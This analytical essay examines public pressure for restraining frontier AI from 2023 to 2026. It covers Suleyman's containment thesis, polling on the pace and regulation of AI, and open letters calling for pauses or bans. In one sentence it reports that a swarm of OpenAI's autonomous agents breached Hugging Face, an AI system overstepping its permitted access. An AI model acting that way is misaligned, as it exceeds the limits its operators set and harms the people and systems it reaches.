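# Public pressure for AI restraint and its record to 2026

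## The 2023 claim that citizens must force containment

Since 2023, voters, campaigners, researchers and some employees of artificial intelligence (AI) companies have pressed governments and the companies to slow, limit or stop parts of AI development. They have used open letters, street protest, lobbying, election money and objections to new data centres. Much of the pressure concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. The restraint they seek ranges from a compulsory safety test to a ban, and it can come by law or by a company's own choice.

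In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, written with Michael Bhaskar, Mustafa Suleyman argues that AI and other powerful technologies will escape human control unless citizens demand otherwise. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Google acquired, and later Inflection AI. He has run Microsoft AI since 2024.

### Containment, and why nobody supplies it unasked

Suleyman calls the goal containment. *From the Page* (Suleyman, 2025), an extract from the book released by his publisher, defines it as the ability to control and limit technologies and, "if need be", to close them down at any stage of development or deployment. In some circumstances that includes stopping a technology from spreading at all. By this definition, a law that makes companies publish safety reports restrains them a little, but it does not achieve containment unless somebody also has the power to stop a system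 and could really use it. Containment does not amount to a ban, however. *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024), an essay from the January after the book came out, describes the aim as keeping the technology safe and controlled, with people "capable, at the limit, of saying no".

He devotes most of the book to the difficulty of containment. In their 2024 review, *AI's Wave*, Mitcham and Fuchs estimate that three-quarters of the book supports the claim in an early chapter's title, "Containment Is Not Possible". The last two chapters are titled "Containment Must Be Possible" and "Ten Steps Toward Containment".

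Containment is difficult partly because inventors lose control of their inventions. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and to help the blind, and he was horrified when most buyers wanted music. Refrigerator makers did not intend to damage the ozone layer. Useful inventions also get cheaper and spread. In the 2024 essay, Suleyman recalls that Europe had one printing press in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. He considers nuclear weapons only a partial exception, because thousands of warheads are still deployed and there have been many close calls.

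He thinks AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms) will be harder to contain than most technologies. Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025) list the four features he blames in a review that shares the book's title, *The Coming Wave*. Both technologies have general uses, improve very fast, let a small group have a disproportionate effect, and operate with growing autonomy.

None of this would rule out restraint if the people in charge wanted it enough, but Suleyman thinks they have too many reasons to carry on. Scientists crave recognition, and leaders suffer from what he calls pessimism aversion, a habit of turning away from bad news. Technology also grows out of billions of small contributions that nobody coordinates. SuperSummary, a publisher of study guides, quotes him describing it as "one big slime mold slowly rolling toward an inevitable future". He thinks only the nation-state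 has a chance of containing the wave, but he finds it in poor condition. In SuperSummary's account, more countries have slid backward on measures of democracy since 2010 than have progressed, and trust in government has eroded, especially in America. According to SuperSummary's *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman considers regulation, the answer most people reach for, useful but too slow to do the job alone.

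Companies compete, states are weak and regulators lag behind the laboratories, so the public has to push all of them.

### The ten steps and the one for citizens

In the last chapter, Suleyman arranges his ten steps as concentric circles, starting with the few people who build the systems and widening to include everyone. Three of the steps are technical safety research, audits that check whether safety measures work, and choke points, such as the supply of advanced chips, at which governments can slow development. Three more call for critics to build the technology themselves, businesses to have incentives that fit containment as well as profit, and governments to build and license technology as well as regulate it. Another three are international alliances and treaties, a culture in which engineers share their failures, and coherence, meaning that all the other steps reinforce one another.

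The remaining step, ninth in his order, is movements. *Technological Containtment*, a P2P Foundation wiki page of notes on the book, reproduces the step's one-line description: the whole programme needs public input, including "to put pressure on each component and make it accountable". Citizens therefore have a job at all the other steps, pressing companies to accept audits, legislators to fund safety work, and governments to sign treaties. Suleyman observes that people who write about technology keep saying what "we" must do, though no "we" exists that could do it, and Mitcham and Fuchs quote his reply to his own objection: "let's build one."

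In the 2024 essay, Suleyman goes a little further, calling for a "massive global movement" in which consumers and citizens "agitate for and expect responsible technology", much as demand for green energy moved companies and governments. The comparison conflates two kinds of pressure. Buyers can act on a company directly by switching supplier and need no majority, while voters act on a legislature, usually through a party, and their cause competes with every other issue on the ballot. Suleyman wants both kinds of pressure and does not say which matters more for AI.

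Several reviewers doubted the whole programme. Mitcham and Fuchs found "something deeply naive and unrealistic" in many of the proposals. They responded to Suleyman's call for an Apollo programme for AI safety by arguing that putting a man on the moon, though daunting, was a much more tractable problem. Worley, a US Air Force captain who reviewed *The Coming Wave* for Air University Press, called most or all of the steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of bureaucracy and cost, though he thought them a fair start for discussion. Khooshabeh and Underwood objected to the reliance on the nation-state, arguing that no single state can contain something that almost anyone will eventually be able to use. The reviewer for Diplomatic Courier expected political inertia and geopolitics to work against containment.

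These criticisms mostly concern the technical and governmental steps. The criticism of movements comes from a weaker source, an anonymous reviewer at Prometheus Root, who called mass social movements, treaties and corporate accountability correct as aspirations but "underspecified as mechanisms". The point is still a good one, and it is a stronger objection to the claim about citizens than the charge of being unrealistic. Unlike an Apollo programme, a call for movements that specifies no demand, target or sanction can hardly fail, because almost any later event could pass as a success. Suleyman's 2024 essay mentions licensing regimes and treaties as worth having, but it names no organisation to join and no bill to support.

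### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

To test the claim one has to give it a definite form, and Suleyman's language allows at least three.

Taken literally, the 2023 claim means that AI cannot be contained without public pressure. A record in which every serious restraint on AI followed an organised public demand would support the claim, particularly if restraint was also missing wherever the demand was missing. The claim would be seriously weakened if officials and experts had written a binding limit on frontier models while the public paid no attention, because the push would have come from someone other than the public.

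A stronger version of the claim is that public pressure is sufficient, so restraint follows wherever enough people want it badly enough. A large, lasting and organised majority that got nothing would be evidence against this. A defender can always reply that the pressure was too weak, so a fair test has to measure its strength beforehand, in votes, members, money or poll answers, rather than infer it from the result.

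The modest version of the claim is that public pressure makes restraint more likely, earlier or stricter than it would otherwise have been. Evidence for this has to be comparative, such as two jurisdictions with similar politics but different levels of campaigning, a bill whose text changed after a campaign, or an executive who cancelled a project and cited the protests as the reason. Even this version would be doubtful if outcomes were the same with and without campaigns, or if drafters had settled a rule's content before any campaign began.

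Suleyman rules out the idea that public pressure is enough for containment, since movements are only one of his ten steps and the tenth requires all the steps to work together. He comes close to calling public pressure necessary when he writes that "all of this needs public input at every level". But nobody has yet contained frontier AI in his sense, so there is no case of full containment whose causes can be studied. Since 2023 there have been only partial restraints, such as a statute in one place and a delayed release in another. A partial restraint that arrived without public pressure weakens the claim that pressure is necessary, but does not quite refute it, because Suleyman could answer that a handful of such measures falls far short of containment.

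### From concern to a binding rule

Public concern has to pass through several stages before it binds anyone. People first have to notice the subject (attention) and take a side when asked about it (preference). That preference then has to affect how they vote or spend their money and time. Political scientists call this salience, and it can be close to zero even for an opinion that nearly everyone shares. Next comes organisation, when people who care find each other and acquire staff, funds and a specific demand. A legislature or a company then has to decide in their favour. In a legislature, the demand must pass every veto point, a stage such as a committee or a presidential signature at which one actor can stop a bill. The last stage is a rule that somebody can enforce.

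Real cases skip stages. A small organised group can persuade a legislator while most voters have never heard of the issue, and a company can retreat at the first sign of public anger because it fears what might follow. The sequence is useful mainly for locating failures. When nearly everyone polled agrees but no law has passed, it helps identify the stage at which public concern stopped having an effect.

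The chain ends in either binding law or a voluntary commitment. Binding law is a statute or regulation backed by penalties or enforceable orders. A voluntary commitment, such as a pledge, a company's safety framework or an accord without penalties, counts as restraint while it is kept, but whoever made it can revise it or drop it. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, for example, Suleyman (2025) writes that Microsoft AI is "not building a superintelligence at any cost, with no limits". Anyone can cite that promise, but the essay includes no penalty for breaking it, and Microsoft judges what the limits are.

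### Other places restraint might come from

One rival account suggests that the force that matters may be experts who persuade officials and executives directly, rather than the public. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports a similar appeal from Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Suleyman and still runs it. He wanted a US standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, with a coordinated slowdown between laboratories possible if major risks emerged. Insiders made both appeals to government without needing a mass movement.

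Another account, Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, traces company heads' change of mind about slowing AI development partly to incidents with existing models. In the most prominent, a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents breached Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for open-source AI. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow improvements in frontier capabilities when safeguards could not keep up. According to the report, he said that similar proposals had not made much sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own, and that current systems provided far more evidence of how they fail.

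Commercial and state interests may also be enough to bring about containment without public pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* noted that companies and countries are under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A rule that binds everyone removes that penalty, and an established firm might also welcome one that costs smaller rivals more. Governments have their own reasons to restrict chip exports to a competitor, whatever their citizens think about AI. Suleyman, however, told CNBC of the calls for caution after the Hugging Face breach, "I don't think it's self-interested," as quoted in Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI's 'Hugging Face' incident*.

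These accounts overlap with the one about citizens, and accidents are hard to assign to either. An accident can frighten executives directly, or it can frighten voters who then frighten executives, and the public plays a part only in the second case. Business Standard describes the first, but company heads have an obvious reason to say that evidence moved them and public pressure did not. In *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*, a Decoder interview published by The Verge in June 2026, Nilay Patel put to Suleyman the contrary view that the industry had promised to replace everyone's job, met political pushback, and softened its language. Suleyman denied that his own views had changed in the previous six months and pointed to his book. An executive's account of his own motives is weak evidence, and so is a similarity between several executives' talking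 points. Dates and drafts are better evidence because they can show whether a rule followed a campaign or an incident, whose wording the drafters adopted, and whether the companies it binds had asked for it.

### Suleyman at Microsoft

When the book came out, Suleyman told Axios that keeping human control of AI would take the same kind of long-range plan as the Cold War (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023). In an interview with Wiblin and Harris that year, his main fear was that small groups would get hold of dangerous capabilities (*Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, 2023). He was not yet as worried about runaway superintelligence, and he put misaligned autonomous AI perhaps a decade off.

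By November 2025 he was leading a new superintelligence team at Microsoft. He defines superintelligence as a system that goes far beyond human performance, and in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* he proposed a version with limited autonomy and a focus on particular fields such as medicine. He had met no developer, safety researcher or policy expert with "a reassuring answer" to how anyone could guarantee safety, and he described a collective action problem in which less safe systems might develop faster. His remedy was coordination across companies, governments "and beyond". In that passage he includes the public among the parties he wants to talk with, a much milder role than the agitation he had asked for in January 2024.

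His interviews that month show that his position leaves room for fast development. He told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs "would just be a crazy suicide mission". Speaking to Fortune (2025) about David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser and an opponent of heavy regulation, he said, "David's totally right, we should accelerate", and added that developers should go as fast as possible without letting the technology harm people. The two statements are compatible, but how much the second restrains developers depends on who judges the harm. Without a law, Microsoft makes that judgment for its own models.

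In the June 2026 Decoder interview, Suleyman called superintelligence "just around the corner" and said that Microsoft could not depend on another company for it indefinitely. He placed the singularity, by which he meant a superintelligence improving itself without limit, decades away. When Patel raised the bans on data centres and the booing of AI at graduation ceremonies, Suleyman answered that change happens because people protest, campaign and make their voices heard, and that this was "the process working as intended". He said people would be right to reject superintelligence if it failed to make them healthier and happier. These remarks are the closest he has come to the book's ninth step since joining Microsoft.

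Suleyman has been more careful about slowing AI development than some of his press coverage suggests. According to a Financial Express headline in September 2026, he backed calls for slower development. In the remarks quoted in the article, he called the leaders' warnings "responsible" and the resulting debate healthy, and he said that regulation "is not a nasty, dangerous word". He did not ask Microsoft or anyone else to slow down. In October, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*, he told staff that Microsoft now had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. A month later, in *Really, really nervous*, Abhijith M B (2026) reported Suleyman's view that AI improving AI is a dangerous capability, and remarked that Microsoft was still racing to the frontier.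 In his own book, Suleyman predicts roughly this behaviour from people who build a technology and can see its risks, though a commercial motive would also explain it.

He praises protest in general and once called for a mass movement, but he does not endorse any named movement, campaign, open letter or bill in either essay or in the Decoder interview.

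## What the public says it wants, and how much it cares

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, polled 2,140 adults from NORC's randomly sampled panel between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) answered "too quickly".

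AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, and slightly fewer gave competing with China that rating.

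"Human control" is very close to Suleyman's definition of containment, so this appears to be the demand he hoped citizens would make. But it is an easy demand to express, since the question mentioned no specific measure or trade-off, and few people would tell an interviewer that human control of AI is unimportant. The question about pace is better evidence, because anyone without a complaint could answer "about right", and only 27% did.

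### Slower, but not stopped

YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September 2026. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, the public wants to slow AI development "but not stop it". Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were optimistic about scientific advances.

Other polls also found more support for regulating AI than for stopping its development. In an American survey by Public First, a policy research firm, majorities supported labels on AI-generated content, legal liability for AI companies and compulsory disclosure about models and their training. A ban on new AI research was one of only three proposals that more people called bad than good. Daniel Colson directs the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation and commissions polls about it. He told Time that in his polling "stopping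 AI development is not seen as an option", though voters also thought it risky to give the industry free rein.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, got a more drastic result in a poll it released in October 2025. The poll accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which FLI defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that only 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, while 73% supported robust regulation. On a separate question, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable.

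Max Tegmark, FLI's president, used the first of these numbers to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That does not follow, because the other 95% could include people who want light rules, people who want superintelligence soon but under regulation, and people with no opinion. The relevant figure is 64%, and even those respondents accepted superintelligence on a condition.

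People agree even less about who should restrain AI. Gallup ran a survey in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if capabilities developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. But 54% thought the US government should write the rules for companies, and 53% thought the companies should write a shared set themselves. Respondents agreed more about testing, which 72% wanted independent experts to do. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted.

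Fox News found even less agreement when it asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI. The technology industry itself drew 28%, state governments 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, while about one in ten wanted no regulation at all (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). A member of Congress could learn from such polls that voters want caution, but not which bill they would support.

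### What has changed since 2023

Since 2021, Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling institute, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). The latest round surveyed 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026). Each party includes the independents who lean towards it.

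| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 45 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 45 | 31 |
| 2023 | 52 | 59 | 46 |
| 2024 | 51 | 55 | 46 |
| 2025 | 50 | 50 | 51 |
| 2026 | 52 | 49 | 56 |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and the national figure has hardly changed since, despite three more years of campaigning. The June interviews took place before the Hugging Face breach in July, so the figure does not reflect any effect the breach had on opinion.

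Overall concern has held steady, but the parties have swapped places. In 2023 Republicans were more worried than Democrats by 13 points, and by 2026 Democrats were more worried by 7 points. Most of the change came from liberal Democrats, whose concern rose from 45% to 63% over those three years, and conservative Republicans, whose concern fell by 14 points. A likely reason is that President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and partisans often follow a president's lead, though Pew's figures cannot show the cause. The swap matters for legislation. In 2023 a campaigner could present AI as an issue on which the parties barely differed, with Republicans if anything keener on restraint. By September 2026, AP-NORC found Democrats 22 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too fast.

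Young adults have also become more wary of AI. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the share of under-30s who are more concerned than excited at 55%, the first time it has passed half. Gallup and Bentley University separately ask whether AI does more harm than good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 47% of adults under 30 chose "more harm", up from 30% in 2023. Among all adults, the share fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026.

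Older people are not always more relaxed about AI than younger people. In the 2025 Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right, against 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*. That question was about how companies should behave, while Gallup's was about AI's effect on society, so both results can be correct.

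Opinion has hardened most plainly on jobs. The share of adults who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). Quinnipiac also found that 55% expect AI to do more harm than good in their own day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who call themselves angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

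Support for more regulation of AI also rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026, to 66%, according to Navigator Research, a progressive polling project. In October, 12% wanted less. *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) reports majorities for more regulation among Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%).

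Worry about jobs extends well beyond the United States. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of people in 37 countries. It describes a mixture of concern and excitement about AI in general, and pessimism about its effects on employment and economic inequality. The survey is weak evidence of a worldwide demand for restraint, because someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may want it slowed, or may want retraining, higher benefits or a national AI industry.

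### Support is not salience

Answering a poll requires no sacrifice, and pollsters usually ask about one subject at a time, but a single vote has to cover every issue. Someone who wants strict rules for AI but cares more about the price of petrol will probably vote for a candidate who promises cheaper petrol and no AI rules. If most of the 64% are like this, support for restraint is high but its salience is low, and a politician can ignore them on AI and lose almost no votes.

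The strictest common test of salience is an open question with no suggested answers. Gallup regularly asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). The closest category to AI in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* is "Advancement of computers/technology", which never rose above 1% between April and October 2026. In October, a month before the midterm elections, 26% of Americans named the government and 17% named the cost of living.

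The figure is much higher when pollsters give respondents a list of issues. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) shows that 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. That placed it eleventh of 16 issues, one point behind gun policy and 40 points behind the economy. Democratic voters (54%) were more likely than Republican voters (34%) to call it very important.

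Neither number quite measures how many people would vote based on AI. The list can overstate that number because it reminds people of an issue they might not have thought of and lets them call everything very important. Gallup's question probably understates it, because a warehouse worker who fears replacement by a robot may answer "unemployment", and someone angry about a data centre's effect on electricity bills may answer "cost of living". People can clearly worry about AI without ranking it first. Half of the 5,062 adults in Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public’s Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, but more were very concerned about petrol and energy prices (74%), food and consumer goods (73%), healthcare (69%) and housing (66%).

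Pew also asked voters, in an open-ended question, what they most wanted to hear congressional candidates talk about. *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, an article in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, reports that 29% named economic issues and 9% named ethics in government, the second most common answer, so AI cannot have exceeded 9%. The article also describes a September Emerson College poll in which AI regulation was among the leading factors in voters' decisions, along with the Iran war, jobs, tariffs, petrol prices and immigration. That poll is the best evidence that AI had become a voting issue for a fair number of people. Navigator also found more Americans wanting the president and Congress to make AI a priority, though it still ranked behind inflation and the economy.

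Polls that ask only about AI can make the issue seem to decide votes. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The *AI Polling Memo* (2026) from the advocacy group Public Citizen cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a local candidate who "supports regulating AI because the risks it poses are so large". That wording includes an argument for regulation, and respondents knew nothing else about the candidate. On a real ballot they would know the candidate's party, which settles most votes.

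Voters normally punish one party by choosing the other, but those who care about AI may trust neither. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted the Democratic Party more on AI and 21% the Republican Party, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Only about half of those who identified with each party thought it was the better equipped to handle AI. Many people also doubted the government. In a May 2026 CBS News poll of 2,064 adults (*Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*), two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure appropriate use.

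Data centres are the exception. In Pew's October survey, 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres near where they live, including 43% who disliked them "a lot", while 8% liked them. Even among Republican voters, more disliked such leaders (44%) than liked them (14%), and most of the rest were indifferent. A data centre has a specific location, and often a named official who approved it, so people can vote on their opinion of it much more easily than on their opinion of frontier AI.

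### What happens when the question mentions China

Opponents of strict rules often argue that regulation would give China the lead. Swartz points out in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have all made this argument. Several pollsters have mentioned China in their questions, and the results depend heavily on how they mention it.

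For AIPI's first well-known poll, in August 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 Americans whether they preferred slowing down or speeding up AI development. The question did not mention China. Respondents chose slowing down by 72% to 8%, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI, to manage potential risks. Only two in ten preferred rapid advancement, even though the question presented it as a way to stay ahead of countries like China. But the question didn't mention any downside to being careful, so a respondent could choose caution and assume that the United States would stay ahead anyway.

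Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and responsible development, "even if this meant other countries like China taking the lead". The frontier drew 43% and responsible development 35%, whereas the Fox poll found a four-to-one majority for caution. The clause about China can't be credited with the whole difference, because the two firms polled different people at different times and used different wording ("responsible" rather than "careful").

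Change Research, a polling firm that works mostly for Democrats, also included a tradeoff in its question but got the opposite result from Public First. In its April 2026 poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter rules even if that meant potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. Even with that condition, more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. "Potentially ceding" the lead is milder wording than China "taking the lead", which may explain part of the difference between the two polls.

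In 2024, America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same voters one question twice, before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still wanted policies that limit development. Respondents heard one side's best argument and no reply, so the argument might gain less in an open debate, but 14 points is still a large shift for a single message.

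Most Americans want both AI safety rules and a lead over other countries. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and many of them must also have been among the 80% who preferred to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* asked 2,000 Americans whether AI was a competition the country must win and reported "a resounding yes". How strong this support looks again depends on the response scale. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, 43% said extremely or very important and 22% said not too or not at all important.

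Support is higher when a question mentions jobs. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll quoted by Public Citizen, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and almost 75% thought the government should act to prevent job losses from AI. The second question names a concrete harm, but it also concerns a different policy, since a government can protect jobs without slowing AI development.

### Shallow opinions and interested pollsters

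Sceptics might object that most people know little about AI and respond from mood, and that campaigners buy polls whose wording guarantees the result. Both objections have some merit. AIPI and FLI want restraint and publish polls to promote it. In 2023, the year AIPI reported 72% for slowing down, *AIMS*, another survey of American attitudes, found that only 49% thought AI development was too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. Those two groups made up almost half of the AIMS sample, whereas only a fifth of AIPI's respondents chose neither slower nor faster.

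Commercial polls can lean the same way. The Axios Harris poll asked people to choose between "getting AI right" and rushing and risking mistakes. The wording favored the first option, which 77% chose. Even a well-worded question can produce unstable answers. Gallup's "more harm than good" figure fell by nine points in two years and then rose by eight in one.

Pollsters with no campaign to run also keep finding majorities on the same side. AP-NORC's 64% to 8% in 2026 is fairly close to AIPI's 72% to 8% in 2023. In a May 2026 YouGov poll for The Economist, 71% called the pace too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). About six in ten said the use of AI was moving too quickly in a Fox News poll described in Bevan's *To AI or Not To AI?* (2026). On regulation, Rutgers gave respondents a good reason for either answer, strict rules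 because of AI's potential risks or minimal rules to promote innovation, and they chose strict rules by 59% to 25%. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 65% supported government regulation. The independent figures are mostly somewhat lower than the campaigners', which suggests that advocacy polls exaggerate the size of a real majority.

Public concern about AI has also become harder to attribute to ignorance, because more people now use the technology. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, and about a quarter used one daily. Majorities still thought AI was advancing too quickly. Rutgers found worry among people who use AI as well as those who avoid it. Using a chatbot doesn't teach people how a frontier model might escape human control,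 and few voters could judge a technical safety standard. But if concern came mainly from unfamiliarity, it should have fallen as use spread.

People also judge AI differently from one area to another, which suggests they are expressing more than a general mood. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 about AI's likely effects over the next ten years. In its *AI Topline*, 57% expected a positive effect on medical research, 14% on household utility costs, and 5% on relations between the United States and China.

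Other polls corroborate the general preference for caution better than they corroborate FLI's 64% on superintelligence. AP-NORC, Rutgers and Annenberg asked about pace, priorities and regulation, and somebody can want AI slower and better regulated without having a view on a system that outperforms all humans. CBS News found that the public did not want to stop AI development, which does not contradict FLI's result, because a ban on superintelligence would let other AI development continue. Campaigners for such a ban therefore have to rely much more on FLI's own poll than campaigners for slower development or stricter rules, who can cite several pollsters with no stake in the answer.

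## Open letters and statements from 2023 to 2026

People who sign an open letter publicly endorse a demand worded by its organisers, whereas poll respondents give their own opinions and their names are kept private. The four best-known open letters on AI since 2023 called for a six-month halt, recognition of a risk, a conditional ban, and help in preparing to slow down later. Only the proposed halt had a time limit, and the companies ignored it.

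### What a letter can do

Most legislators cannot judge a technical argument about AI, so they look at who is making it. An open letter signed by many professors is useful to a legislator who has heard that only cranks worry about losing control of AI. Its release also gives reporters an event to cover, which a steady level of concern does not.

Signatures can also make an opinion safer to express. A researcher may keep quiet about a worry because her colleagues never mention it, and they may be quiet for the same reason. The Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, says one aim of its *Statement on AI Risk* is to create "common knowledge", so that people who take the severe risks seriously can see how many others do too. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees made a similar point in a letter about military uses of AI. They accused US officials of trying to divide the companies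 by making each fear that the other would give in. That strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

A letter can therefore help draw attention and shape preferences, which are early stages on the way to a binding rule. But it doesn't compel anyone to act, and a signer who does nothing else gives politicians no reason to fear losing a vote.

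### A six-month pause, March 2023

FLI published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers called on all AI laboratories to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. They cited the risks of propaganda, job automation, human obsolescence and loss of control over civilisation.

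More than 30,000 people signed. They included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known AI researchers, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

The demand was specific enough that its failure was easy to see, since no leading laboratory announced a pause and no government imposed one. In *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi*, a Turkish translation of an article in The Independent, Cuthbertson (2026) writes that the industry took no notice and that some signers later started their own AI ventures. Musk announced his company xAI in July 2023, less than four months after the letter came out.

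The letter's wording was hard to apply because there was no agreed way to measure whether an unfinished model was "more powerful than GPT-4", and outsiders could not see what a company was training. A company that paused alone would also have given its rivals a six-month advantage. The letter asked everyone to pause, but its only means of securing a pause was an appeal to governments, which had no ready power to impose one.

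### One sentence on extinction, May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of experts and public figures signed it, including more than 100 professors of AI. Among the signatories were Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

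Those executives could sign because the sentence required nothing of them. The Center for AI Safety later explained that it had meant to establish a consensus about the risk, whereas FLI's pause letter had called for a specific policy on a clear time frame. The statement did well as an attempt to build consensus. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament, which is unusually direct evidence of a letter's influence. But the statement did not prompt the EU's AI Act, which the Commission had proposed two years earlier.

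The statement was newsworthy because of who signed it, but the signatures also led some newspapers to suspect a publicity exercise or an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies obtain rules that suit them.

### A conditional ban, October 2025

FLI launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the launch that day, though FLI's press release is now dated March 2026. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in".

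This demand is narrower than the 2023 pause because it leaves existing AI alone, but much larger because the ban has no end date. Both conditions must hold before the ban ends, so an unconvinced public could keep it in force even if every scientist were satisfied. None of the other three letters gives ordinary people a formal part in the decision. Hardin reports that Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, complained in the press release that nobody building these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK".

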